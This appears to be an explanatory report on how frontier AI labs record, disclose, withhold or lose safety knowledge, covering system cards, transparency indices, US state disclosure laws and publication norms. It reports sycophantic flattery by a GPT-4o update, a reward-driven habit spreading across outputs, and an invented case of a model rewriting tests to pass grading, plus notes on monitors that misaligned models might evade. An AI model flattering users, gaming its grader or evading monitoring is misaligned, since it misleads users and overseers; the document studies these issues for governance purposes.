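# How safety-relevant technical knowledge held by AI labs is documented, shared or lost

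## What counts as safety-relevant technical knowledge, and how can it be lost?

Safety-relevant technical knowledge is anything people know about an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or how it was made, that changes an informed judgement of the harm it could do or how to prevent that harm. Much of it arises inside the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff at these companies, known as frontier developers or labs, learn how a model misbehaves, which training methods cause the misbehaviour and which safeguards fail. The companies publish some of this knowledge in research papers and in the reports that accompany new models. The rest stays in internal files or in the memory of a few employees, and some of it is lost.

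The definition is broad but still excludes a lot. A trick that makes training slightly cheaper, for example, would not normally qualify. A bug in the filter that removes texts about dangerous pathogens from the training data would, because such filtering can keep a model from learning about biological threats, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Before researchers had tested such filters, an engineer might have logged the same bug as routine maintenance.

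### From raw data to release

A model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output. A training procedure sets these numbers automatically, adjusting them bit by bit as the model works through examples. Bengio and colleagues divide the process of developing a model into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and picks up broad patterns of language and fact. Post-training then refines its behaviour. The developer next builds a product around the model (adding, for instance, a filter that blocks harmful requests), deploys it, and continues to monitor and update it. Testing takes place throughout the process.

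Teams learn a great deal during pretraining about what does not work. Before committing to a long run, engineers carry out ablations, which are small training runs that each change one component to test its effect. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company, known for its open models, trained a fairly small one called SmolLM3. Some choices that looked obviously good turned out badly. For example, training on scientific papers can make a small model worse, despite the knowledge in them. Some improvements from the small trials did not carry over to full scale. The team restarted its main run after one trillion of a planned eleven trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Hugging Face complains that published research shows only what worked. This omission matters particularly for safety, because if one lab tries a safeguard,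 finds it useless and publishes nothing, the next lab may well try it again or, worse, rely on it.

Post-training gives developers a different kind of knowledge, about mistakes in what they chose to reward. Its main method is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update. Engineers give the model a prompt, collect its responses, score them with a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This tends to reinforce any behavior that raises the score, including behavior nobody intended.

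The cause of a model's habit can be hard to find. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins habitually from GPT-5.1 onwards. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. Months later, investigators noticed that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. They then compared training outputs with and without the creature words and found that the reward signal for the Nerdy style scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit had also spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting. A harmful habit could arise and spread in the same way.

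Testing produces reasons for decisions as well as scores. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests, known problems and safeguards. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that a large increase in capabilities had led it not to make the model generally available. It instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. Any archive will have a model's release date, but the reasoning behind it is easily lost because it survives only if someone wrote it down or still remembers it.

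Labs also use models internally before releasing them to the public, or without releasing them at all, which is called internal deployment. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Staff who work with these systems may be the only people who can see how they fail. Reviewing incident logs can change a lab's view of its own models. After reviewing a set of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic judged the misbehaviour in them more serious than what it had described in earlier system cards.

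### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Test scores, code and incident logs are explicit knowledge because people have put them into words, numbers or symbols that others can store and copy without meeting the author. Tacit knowledge lies in people's skill and judgement. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they use the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons.

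An example from Carrigan (2007), *Learning to build the bomb*, shows why the bracket in that definition matters. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building uranium centrifuges, yet a significant number of the machines went out of balance and broke apart. The engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin, which are enough to unbalance a rotor spinning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. Carrigan estimates that they probably lost weeks of work. The story comes from a television interview with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, so it is an official's version, but it illustrates a common kind of gap. "Wear gloves" is an explicit instruction, and it was missing only because the Iranians did not yet know they needed it. Other skills are hard to write down even when everyone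 knows they matter, and Carrigan observes that people pass these on best in person.

AI labs depend on both sorts. Before a launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model at length to get a feel for its behaviour, a process the company calls "vibe checks". In April 2025 some of these testers reported that an update to the GPT-4o model "felt" slightly off. They did not name the fault, and OpenAI had no launch test that could have identified it. The formal evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease. The model proved sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days and later called the launch the wrong decision. The testers had noticed a real safety problem, but their impressions carried less weight than the measured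 results.

Hugging Face calls model training a "learning-by-doing discipline" in which teams improve by training often. It also estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. This suggests that few people may hold the practical knowledge of an important run, although the estimate covers only the main pretraining work and is weak evidence of how many people share the essential know-how at a frontier lab.

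### Recorded, accessible, usable

Discussions of openness in AI often conflate three separate questions: whether anyone recorded the knowledge, who may see it, and whether anyone can still find and use it.

A lab may keep a record that only ten people are allowed to open. A log open to every employee can still be useless if nobody knows which of several million files to look in, or if the one person who understood its abbreviations has left. An unrecorded fact may still be available to anyone who happens to ask the right engineer. Checking a claim about an old model may also require its weights, the code that ran it and enough computing power to run it again. Requiring labs to keep files therefore does not by itself give outsiders access, and outsiders with a right of access gain little if nobody made a record.

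### An invented example

The following case is invented. A lab uses reinforcement learning to train a model to repair broken computer programs. An automatic grader runs each program's tests and gives full marks if they all pass. The model learns to rewrite the tests so that any program passes. The grader cannot detect this, so the model earns full marks and does it more often. Two engineers notice that scores on this task are climbing faster than on similar ones, and they discover the cheating when they read through the model's work. They also find that the model has begun to cheat on other tasks, where cheating never earned a reward. Their remedy is to have the grader run its own untouched copy of the tests.

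The engineers could fit the fault, the remedy and the list of models that trained on the task on one page, but their sense of what a suspicious score curve looks like might be harder to write down. Four things could happen next.

| Outcome | Did anyone record it? | Who may see it? | Can anyone still find and use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Yes | Anyone | Yes, if the account has enough detail |
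| Recorded but confidential | Yes | Staff with access, and outsiders whom the lab admits | Yes, while the files stay searchable and intelligible |
| Known only to two engineers | No | Whomever the two decide to tell | Only while they remember and stay within reach |
| No longer recoverable | Perhaps once | Nobody | No |

If the lab publishes, other labs can inspect their own graders, academics can test how far the cheating spreads, and a regulator can ask every developer the same question. Publication does not guarantee that anyone, even the lab that made the discovery, will act in time. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it traced the source of the goblins, so it had to fall back on instructing the model to avoid them in its coding product.

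If the finding stays in a confidential file, the lab's teams can fix the grader, examine the affected models and delay a release. An outside evaluator can act on it only if the lab shares it. A rival lab whose grader has the same flaw keeps rewarding the same trick, and customers who use the model to write software get no warning.

Suppose instead that the two engineers fix the task and write nothing down. They and the colleagues they mention it to over lunch can act on what they know, but the company as a body cannot. The manager who approves the release has no reason to ask about the flaw, and a search of the files turns up nothing. A lawyer who tells a regulator in good faith that the lab knows of no such problem is mistaken. If both engineers move to a competitor, the lab also loses their skill in spotting the flaw.

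In the worst case, the engineers have left and forgotten the details, the lab has deleted the task, and any surviving note makes no sense to its readers. Nobody can act on the finding any more, although models that learned to cheat may still be in use. Someone could rediscover the flaw if the old weights still exist, but they would have to repeat all the work of the first discovery. Outsiders can't distinguish this case from those in which the file is confidential or the engineers stay silent, because the public hears nothing in any of them.

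### How secrecy can lead to forgetting

Keeping knowledge secret from others is different from forgetting it, which means the holder no longer knows it. A lab with excellent files can keep a secret for decades without forgetting anything. A lab can also forget something it once published, but its staff can then reread the paper.

That last possibility explains much of how secrecy can lead to forgetting. A published finding also exists outside the organisation, in libraries, other people's code and the training of students who learned it elsewhere. Hugging Face advises teams to start from an established open design because they then inherit the lessons of thousands of earlier experiments, while a team that starts afresh has to rediscover every problem. A secret has no outside copies and few people know it, so each departure takes away a larger share of the knowledge. Successors may not know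 there is anything to look for, and staff who worry about leaks or lawsuits have a reason not to write down the sensitive part.

Tacit knowledge is the easiest to lose because it was never written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and building them again would partly mean reinventing them. American weapons engineers faced a smaller version of this problem when they tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret warhead material. It is less certain that AI knowledge decays in the same way. Far more of it exists as code and data than bomb-making knowledge did in the 1940s, and staff at a lab that is always training models get constant practice.

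### What outsiders do not know

Bengio and colleagues conclude that the public and policymakers have only limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most leading models. They wrote their report with guidance from more than 100 experts, and their advisory panel included nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose along the way and how their models did on internal tests, but much of this remains undisclosed. Some developers are highly transparent, and Bengio and colleagues accept that others can have legitimate reasons for withholding information, such as protecting intellectual property and the security of the model. They add that non-disclosure can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material.

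Outsiders cannot easily gain this knowledge by repeating the work. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues calculate that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at their recent rate of about 3.5 times a year. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have helped somewhat by giving independent researchers capable systems to study. Several jurisdictions have also introduced transparency and incident-reporting rules, but too recently for Bengio and colleagues to judge how useful they are in practice.

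Internal deployment is especially hard to observe from outside a lab. When only employees use a model, there are no outside customers to complain about it and no independent researchers testing it from outside the lab. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) considers what information developers could release about such models.

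## What do AI labs write down, and how long must they keep it?

AI labs write system cards to accompany new models, safety frameworks to set out how they intend to manage severe risks, and risk reports to make their case about how dangerous their models currently are. They also keep internal records, such as test results, training logs and incident files, which few outsiders see. Labs used to decide for themselves what to publish and what to keep, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish some of this material. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027.

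### What the documents contain and leave out

A system card typically covers a model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and the company's arrangements for supervising it. In 2026, Anthropic published detailed test scores for Claude Mythos Preview and acknowledged a large jump in hacking ability. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* also cites Anthropic's statements that its staff used the model widely in the later stages of its development and became, on average, four times as productive. Before wide internal use, the company set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developers intend).

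Cards are weaker on how a lab reached its conclusions. An independent analyst quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* praised OpenAI for sharing its tests of biological risk at all, but could not tell from those multiple-choice tests whether o1-preview met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Labs have also published cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, so until then nobody outside Google could be sure that it had tested the model for safety. OpenAI issued no card for GPT-4.1.

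A safety framework is a company policy, usually built on conditional promises. For example, a lab might commit to adding stronger safeguards if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Frameworks also tend to describe how the company looks for risks, when it would pause development and who makes the decisions. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework describes what the lab plans to do if a safeguard fails, so readers can't learn from it whether one has failed.

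Risk reports come closer to answering that question, and they can cover models that never get a system card because the public never uses them. For its Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic gave internal documents to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and answered METR's questions about them. In 2026 METR published its own risk report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. When a lab writes a report without such a reviewer, it could understate the danger from its internal models and nobody outside the lab would be able to tell.

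Internal records hold the evidence for all of this: full transcripts of tests, the code that ran them, failed experiments, and the messages in which staff argued about a launch. OpenAI disclosed in a post-mortem that its testers were uneasy about the flattering GPT-4o update. Without that disclosure, only internal records would show their unease. A system card is a heavily condensed summary of these records, and once a lab deletes them, nobody can recover the omitted details from the card.

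### Measuring what labs disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures that researchers have repeated over several years. Foundation models are general-purpose models on which companies build other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition. The Index has 100 indicators, each a specific thing a company might disclose, such as the computing power it used in training or the sources of its licensed data. They cover the resources that go into a model, its properties and release, and its use and effects. A company's score out of 100 reflects how many indicators its disclosures satisfy.

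For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. It asked each to submit a report on its own practices. For six of them, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team collected the information itself, partly with AI agents whose findings it checked by hand. Companies could clarify their practices during scoring.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. These scores don't directly track changes in openness, because the method and the set of companies also changed. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports instead of relying on what was already public, and each company made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 they revised the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set a higher standard for several of them. They also added four companies, including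 xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last with 14.

But part of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. OpenAI's fell by 14 points and Anthropic's by only five. Each of these comparisons follows the same company, although the change of indicators affects them too.

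Companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They tend to report tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability or restraint that the test is meant to measure.

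*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined a narrower set of documents. Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The researchers recorded the relevant quotations and their reasoning for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

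Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, and all companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in commitments to serious steps, including pausing development. This wording prevents outsiders from predicting what a company will do or judging afterwards whether it kept its commitment.

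The criteria behind these scores are demanding. They are adapted from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of experience, and they follow an earlier scheme by Siméon Campos, one of the same researchers. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, so they also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The field's youth cannot explain that gap, because a competitor had already made each of those commitments. The scores assess labs' documents rather than their conduct, so a lab may be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

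### A proposal for internal deployments

Labs have no standard format for reporting on the models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes one for models that do sensitive work, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models. It also covers publicly available models, because their riskiest uses may still be inside the company.

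Capabilities are one of four categories of information a lab would report. The lab would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, give their scores on a few tests of AI research and software engineering, and state what share of its computing power for running models goes to the internal ones. Outsiders could then see a jump in ability before a product launch. Competitors could also learn from these figures that a large new training run was under way, and they might race if they saw the lab shift computing power towards internal research.

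Under usage, the lab would list the tasks it gives these models and say how long they run without human steering, whether for seconds or days. It would also state what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. This proportion affects how far an error could spread, because a faulty model that helps train its successor can pass the fault on. Disclosing these details might expose a valuable workflow or embarrass a company that lets its models work with little supervision.

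Safety mitigations include monitoring, other safeguards and how hard the lab has tried to defeat them. This is the most sensitive of the four categories, because describing a monitoring system may help someone evade it. The proposal lists misaligned models as well as human attackers among those who might benefit. The last category, governance, covers prohibited uses, who has access, which behaviours the lab watches for and what it would do if it found them. One risk of disclosing this information is that staff may prefer not to investigate if they expect to have to publish unflattering findings. Another is that a lab could point to a competitor's weaker rules to justify its own.

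To deal with these risks, the proposal would give the public a short summary of each disclosure, redacted if necessary, and give regulators or trusted evaluators the detail. Labs would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. For companies unwilling to do everything at once, the proposal lists four items to start with: the behaviours they monitor and their planned responses, how their internal models exceed public ones, the safeguards in place, and the share of training changes that humans review.

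All of this still depends on the lab reporting honestly. The proposal acknowledges this but argues that labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can be used against them later. This seems optimistic for facts that exist only in the lab's own files, because outsiders have nothing to check the record against.

### What the law requires

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law took effect at the start of 2026. Its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and have, together with their affiliates, annual revenue above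 $500 million.

Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information is enough. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The office must keep these summaries confidential, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

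New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows the same model. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the summaries. Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

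Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, uses the same template but adds a yearly audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and what internal controls it has. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists the permitted grounds for redaction. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the regular summaries on internal use. All three states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, but the deadlines differ.

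| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| **What must be written** | Safety framework; transparency report for each new frontier model; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The same, plus a disclosure statement on the company | Documents on the same template, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit report |
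| **What must be published** | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report; summary and redacted copy of the audit report |
| **What goes to an authority** | Internal-use summaries, to the Office of Emergency Services | Internal-use summaries and disclosure statement, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Internal-use summaries and disclosure statement, to the state emergency management agency; redacted audit report, to the agency and the attorney general |
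| **What may be redacted** | Material whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law | The same | In the audit report: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security |
| **How long it must be kept** | Redacted information: five years | Redacted information: five years | Unredacted audit report: as long as the model is deployed, plus five years |

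The European Union's AI Act puts legal obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, and that signatories must then give their safety frameworks to the EU AI Office. Signatories must also write model reports that describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The Code therefore covers internal deployment, but it does not specify exactly what companies must disclose about it or how much of that should become public.

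Legislators weakened the American laws considerably before passing them. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final Act only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. According to a later California Legislature analysis, legislators also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

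New York's original RAISE Act required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years, according to the National Law Review's summary. It also let state authorities see the unredacted version on request, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The amended redaction clause gives them no such right and cuts the period to a flat five years. Illinois then adopted the original, longer period for its audit reports.

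### What happens to the unredacted text

Suppose a lab removes a paragraph from its transparency report to protect its security, because the paragraph describes how users got past its filter against hacking requests. Under SB 53, the published version must describe what kind of information was removed and why, as far as the lab can do so without revealing the secret. The lab must keep the full paragraph for five years, but it does not have to send it to the Office of Emergency Services or deposit it anywhere else outside the company. Investigators could presumably demand the paragraph using ordinary legal powers, but they would first have to suspect that it mattered.

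The Act does not specify when the five years begin. If they run from publication, a lab that redacted a report in March 2026 could delete the redacted text in March 2031, even if customers were still using the model. The Illinois rule avoids this problem for audit reports. If a lab deploys a model for three years and receives an audit report near the start, it must keep the report for about eight years.

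A more serious gap is that the Californian duty covers only information that a lab redacts from a document it publishes under the Act. The transparency report has to contain summaries, and a lab can write a summary that never mentions the broken filter. It would then have redacted nothing, so the clause as worded would not require it to keep anything. A lab that redacts much of a detailed report must therefore keep more than a lab that publishes a short, vague one.

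The subject matter is also narrow. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's flattering chatbot would probably fall outside this definition, and the hypothetical model that learned to rewrite the tests on its own code might too. SB 53 would not protect the two engineers' page of notes unless the lab treated the cheating as part of a catastrophic risk, put it in a published document and then redacted it. New York's redaction clause has almost the same wording.

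### Arguments for and against these duties

The main argument for mandatory disclosure is that voluntary disclosure has been patchy. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry had no settled norms for transparency and recommended "trust but verify". Companies would publish information to a clear standard, and outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers would help to check it. Another argument is that disclosure helps others prepare for new threats. If a lab learns that its model can explain a new route to a biological weapon, the people who work on defences against such weapons need to know quickly, and they cannot ask about a result they don't know exists.

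Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets, which is a reasonable concern because a rival could learn a lot from how a lab divides its computing power. All three state laws let companies redact such information, but the company itself decides what counts as a secret, and a reader who sees only its justification can do little to challenge it. Labs can also protect secrets by publishing rounded figures or waiting until a sensitive project is over. IBM's score of 95 on the Transparency Index shows that a large company can disclose far more than its competitors do, though IBM sells mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues find that such companies are generally more open.

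Another objection is that disclosure duties produce little besides paperwork. SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. Defenders can reply that regulators can use even a bland statement against the company when the facts emerge, that both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that audits should help. This reply is only partly convincing, because an auditor can check whether a lab did what it promised, but there may be very little to check if the lab promised to act "as appropriate".

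Disclosure could also help attackers. The proposal on internal deployments usefully separates methods that shape a model's behaviour in training from safeguards that catch specific violations. Publishing the training methods seldom reveals a weakness that someone could exploit. Publishing a detailed plan of a monitoring system might, so labs should share it with a regulator or evaluator over a secure channel. Complete secrecy is also a security risk, because outsiders can find flaws that a lab has missed. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found vulnerabilities that the company did not know about.

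These objections all concern what people outside the company might read, so they are much weaker against a duty only to keep records. Competitors learn nothing from a complete file in secure storage. The file does cost money to maintain, thieves may target it, and it may come out in a lawsuit, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to delete old material as soon as the law allows. Yet California and New York require more of labs on publication, where the objections are strongest, than on retention. Neither state's redaction rule requires a lab to keep the test transcripts and training logs that an investigator would later need to find out why a model went wrong.

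## Why is some safety research published and some not?

The state laws require large developers to publish frameworks and reports but let them decide whether and how to share their research. A team that discovers why a model cheats can write a paper, post a short note, tell a few outsiders in confidence or keep the result inside the company. Labs publish less freely than they did ten years ago, sometimes because of real danger and sometimes mainly to protect the company.

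### How the norms changed

For most of the 2010s, the leading AI companies published their research much as universities did. Researchers wanted their names on papers, so companies that hoped to hire them had to let them publish. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

Concern about misuse and the pace of AI led to the first well-known exceptions to open publication. In late 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studied how to control advanced AI, made its new research "nondisclosed by default". It feared that its ideas could help others build powerful systems sooner, so it kept results private unless someone made a case for releasing them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it worried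 that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had published a paper describing the method from the start, so other groups could try to copy the model in the meantime.

OpenAI also withheld its methods when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The technical report left out the model's size and design, the computing power used, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety, but readers could not tell how much each had influenced the decision.

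Google DeepMind has also introduced stricter vetting of papers to protect its lead, the Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that papers the company considers strategic must wait six months, and that one researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper today. The scientists also said that DeepMind had held back work closer to safety, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. This included work showing Google's own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

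According to Berkowitz's summary in *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that researchers learn early on under the new process which work they can publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year. This does not contradict the scientists, since a company can publish that many papers and still withhold the few that would embarrass it.

### What the labs do now

OpenAI has made the broadest public promises about sharing safety research. Its older statement *Our approach to alignment research* commits it to sharing alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so", so that every developer can use the best techniques. It has since started a blog for ideas that are too early or too narrow for a full paper. The first post, *Hello World*, describes the blog as a kind of lab notebook for work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". In *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research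 Blog*, one of the company's alignment researchers wrote that, on joining the team, they had found more safety research than expected, much of it too short or informal for the main company blog. OpenAI also said in a live session, recorded in *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, that labs will need to share safety techniques with one another.

Staff may not decide for themselves what to share. Around the start of October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers it accused of passing confidential information to an outside safety organisation. Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers* quotes the company's statement that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not identify the information, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a safety finding,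 a trade secret or both.

Anthropic also publishes informal work on its *Alignment Science Blog*. Some of it is directly useful to competitors, such as Petri, a free tool for testing how models behave. Another post describes "inoculation prompting", in which developers train a model on examples of cheating but add prompts that explicitly ask it to cheat. The model then does not learn to cheat when nobody asks. A lab with the faulty grader in the invented example could try this immediately. But readers can't infer from the blog what Anthropic keeps private.

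DeepMind's alignment researchers post their informal results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites popular with safety researchers, as one of them explained in a reply to OpenAI's announcement. Another commenter on the announcement mentioned Google's internal restrictions on publication. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration at DeepMind's London offices over a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, which many staff signed as a condition of employment. Dozens of them met to discuss it, according to *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, a Bulgarian summary of the Washington Post's report. It is unclear whether Google would or could enforce the agreement, but one employee thought it was meant to intimidate people. Meta and xAI have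 no well-known public policy on releasing safety research.

### How much stays inside

Outsiders cannot count unpublished papers, so the largest study of the subject counts published ones. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, the researchers classified 1,178 of the papers, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability, with 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. For much of the analysis, they split credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. They also searched titles and abstracts for subjects in which a model in everyday use could do serious harm,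 such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly take place before release, while only universities still paid attention to bias. Only 4% of company papers dealt with the high-risk subjects. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because a company gains little by investigating harm that its own product causes. But the figure for universities was only 6%, even though they have no such product to protect. Access to data may explain more. Only the companies have logs of how people use their models and how the models fail, so outside researchers, who have the strongest motive to study these harms, lack the data to do it.

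The study can't show whether the companies never did the missing research or did it but kept it private. It leaves out system cards and may miss papers that appeared only on Meta's website. Its coverage ends just before the reports about DeepMind's new rules.

Current and former employees have given differing accounts of how freely labs publish safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. That year an outside researcher also questioned a few current and former staff of the leading labs. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that approval now involved more hurdles, and that it was "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution. A former member of OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team remembered being mostly free to publish. A prominent Anthropic employee had said in late 2023 that the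 company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though not all of it came out. Another said in 2025 that researchers there were "generally very free to publish" but weighed the value of a paper against the effort.

These are the impressions of a few unnamed people, and some were out of date when they were reported. They are good evidence that labs hold unpublished safety research, but weak evidence of why. The person who gathered them thought that lack of time and modest results were probably the main reasons.

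### The cost of writing up

Writing a paper can take a researcher away from experiments for weeks, and the result may seem too small to be worth it. This is a fair reason not to write a polished paper about every finding, but it doesn't justify releasing nothing. A dated note with the set-up, the result and the main doubts takes far less time, and OpenAI has a blog for work of this kind. The time is especially hard to justify for someone who finds that a promising safeguard does not work, because they have little to gain from writing it up.

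Readers may treat a preliminary result in a short note as settled. A lab can reduce this risk by stating plainly how thoroughly it has checked the work.

### Information hazards

Some findings could cause harm if published. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Among the types he distinguished, a data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could act on without being given the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a dangerous fact that is already public but that few people have thought to use.

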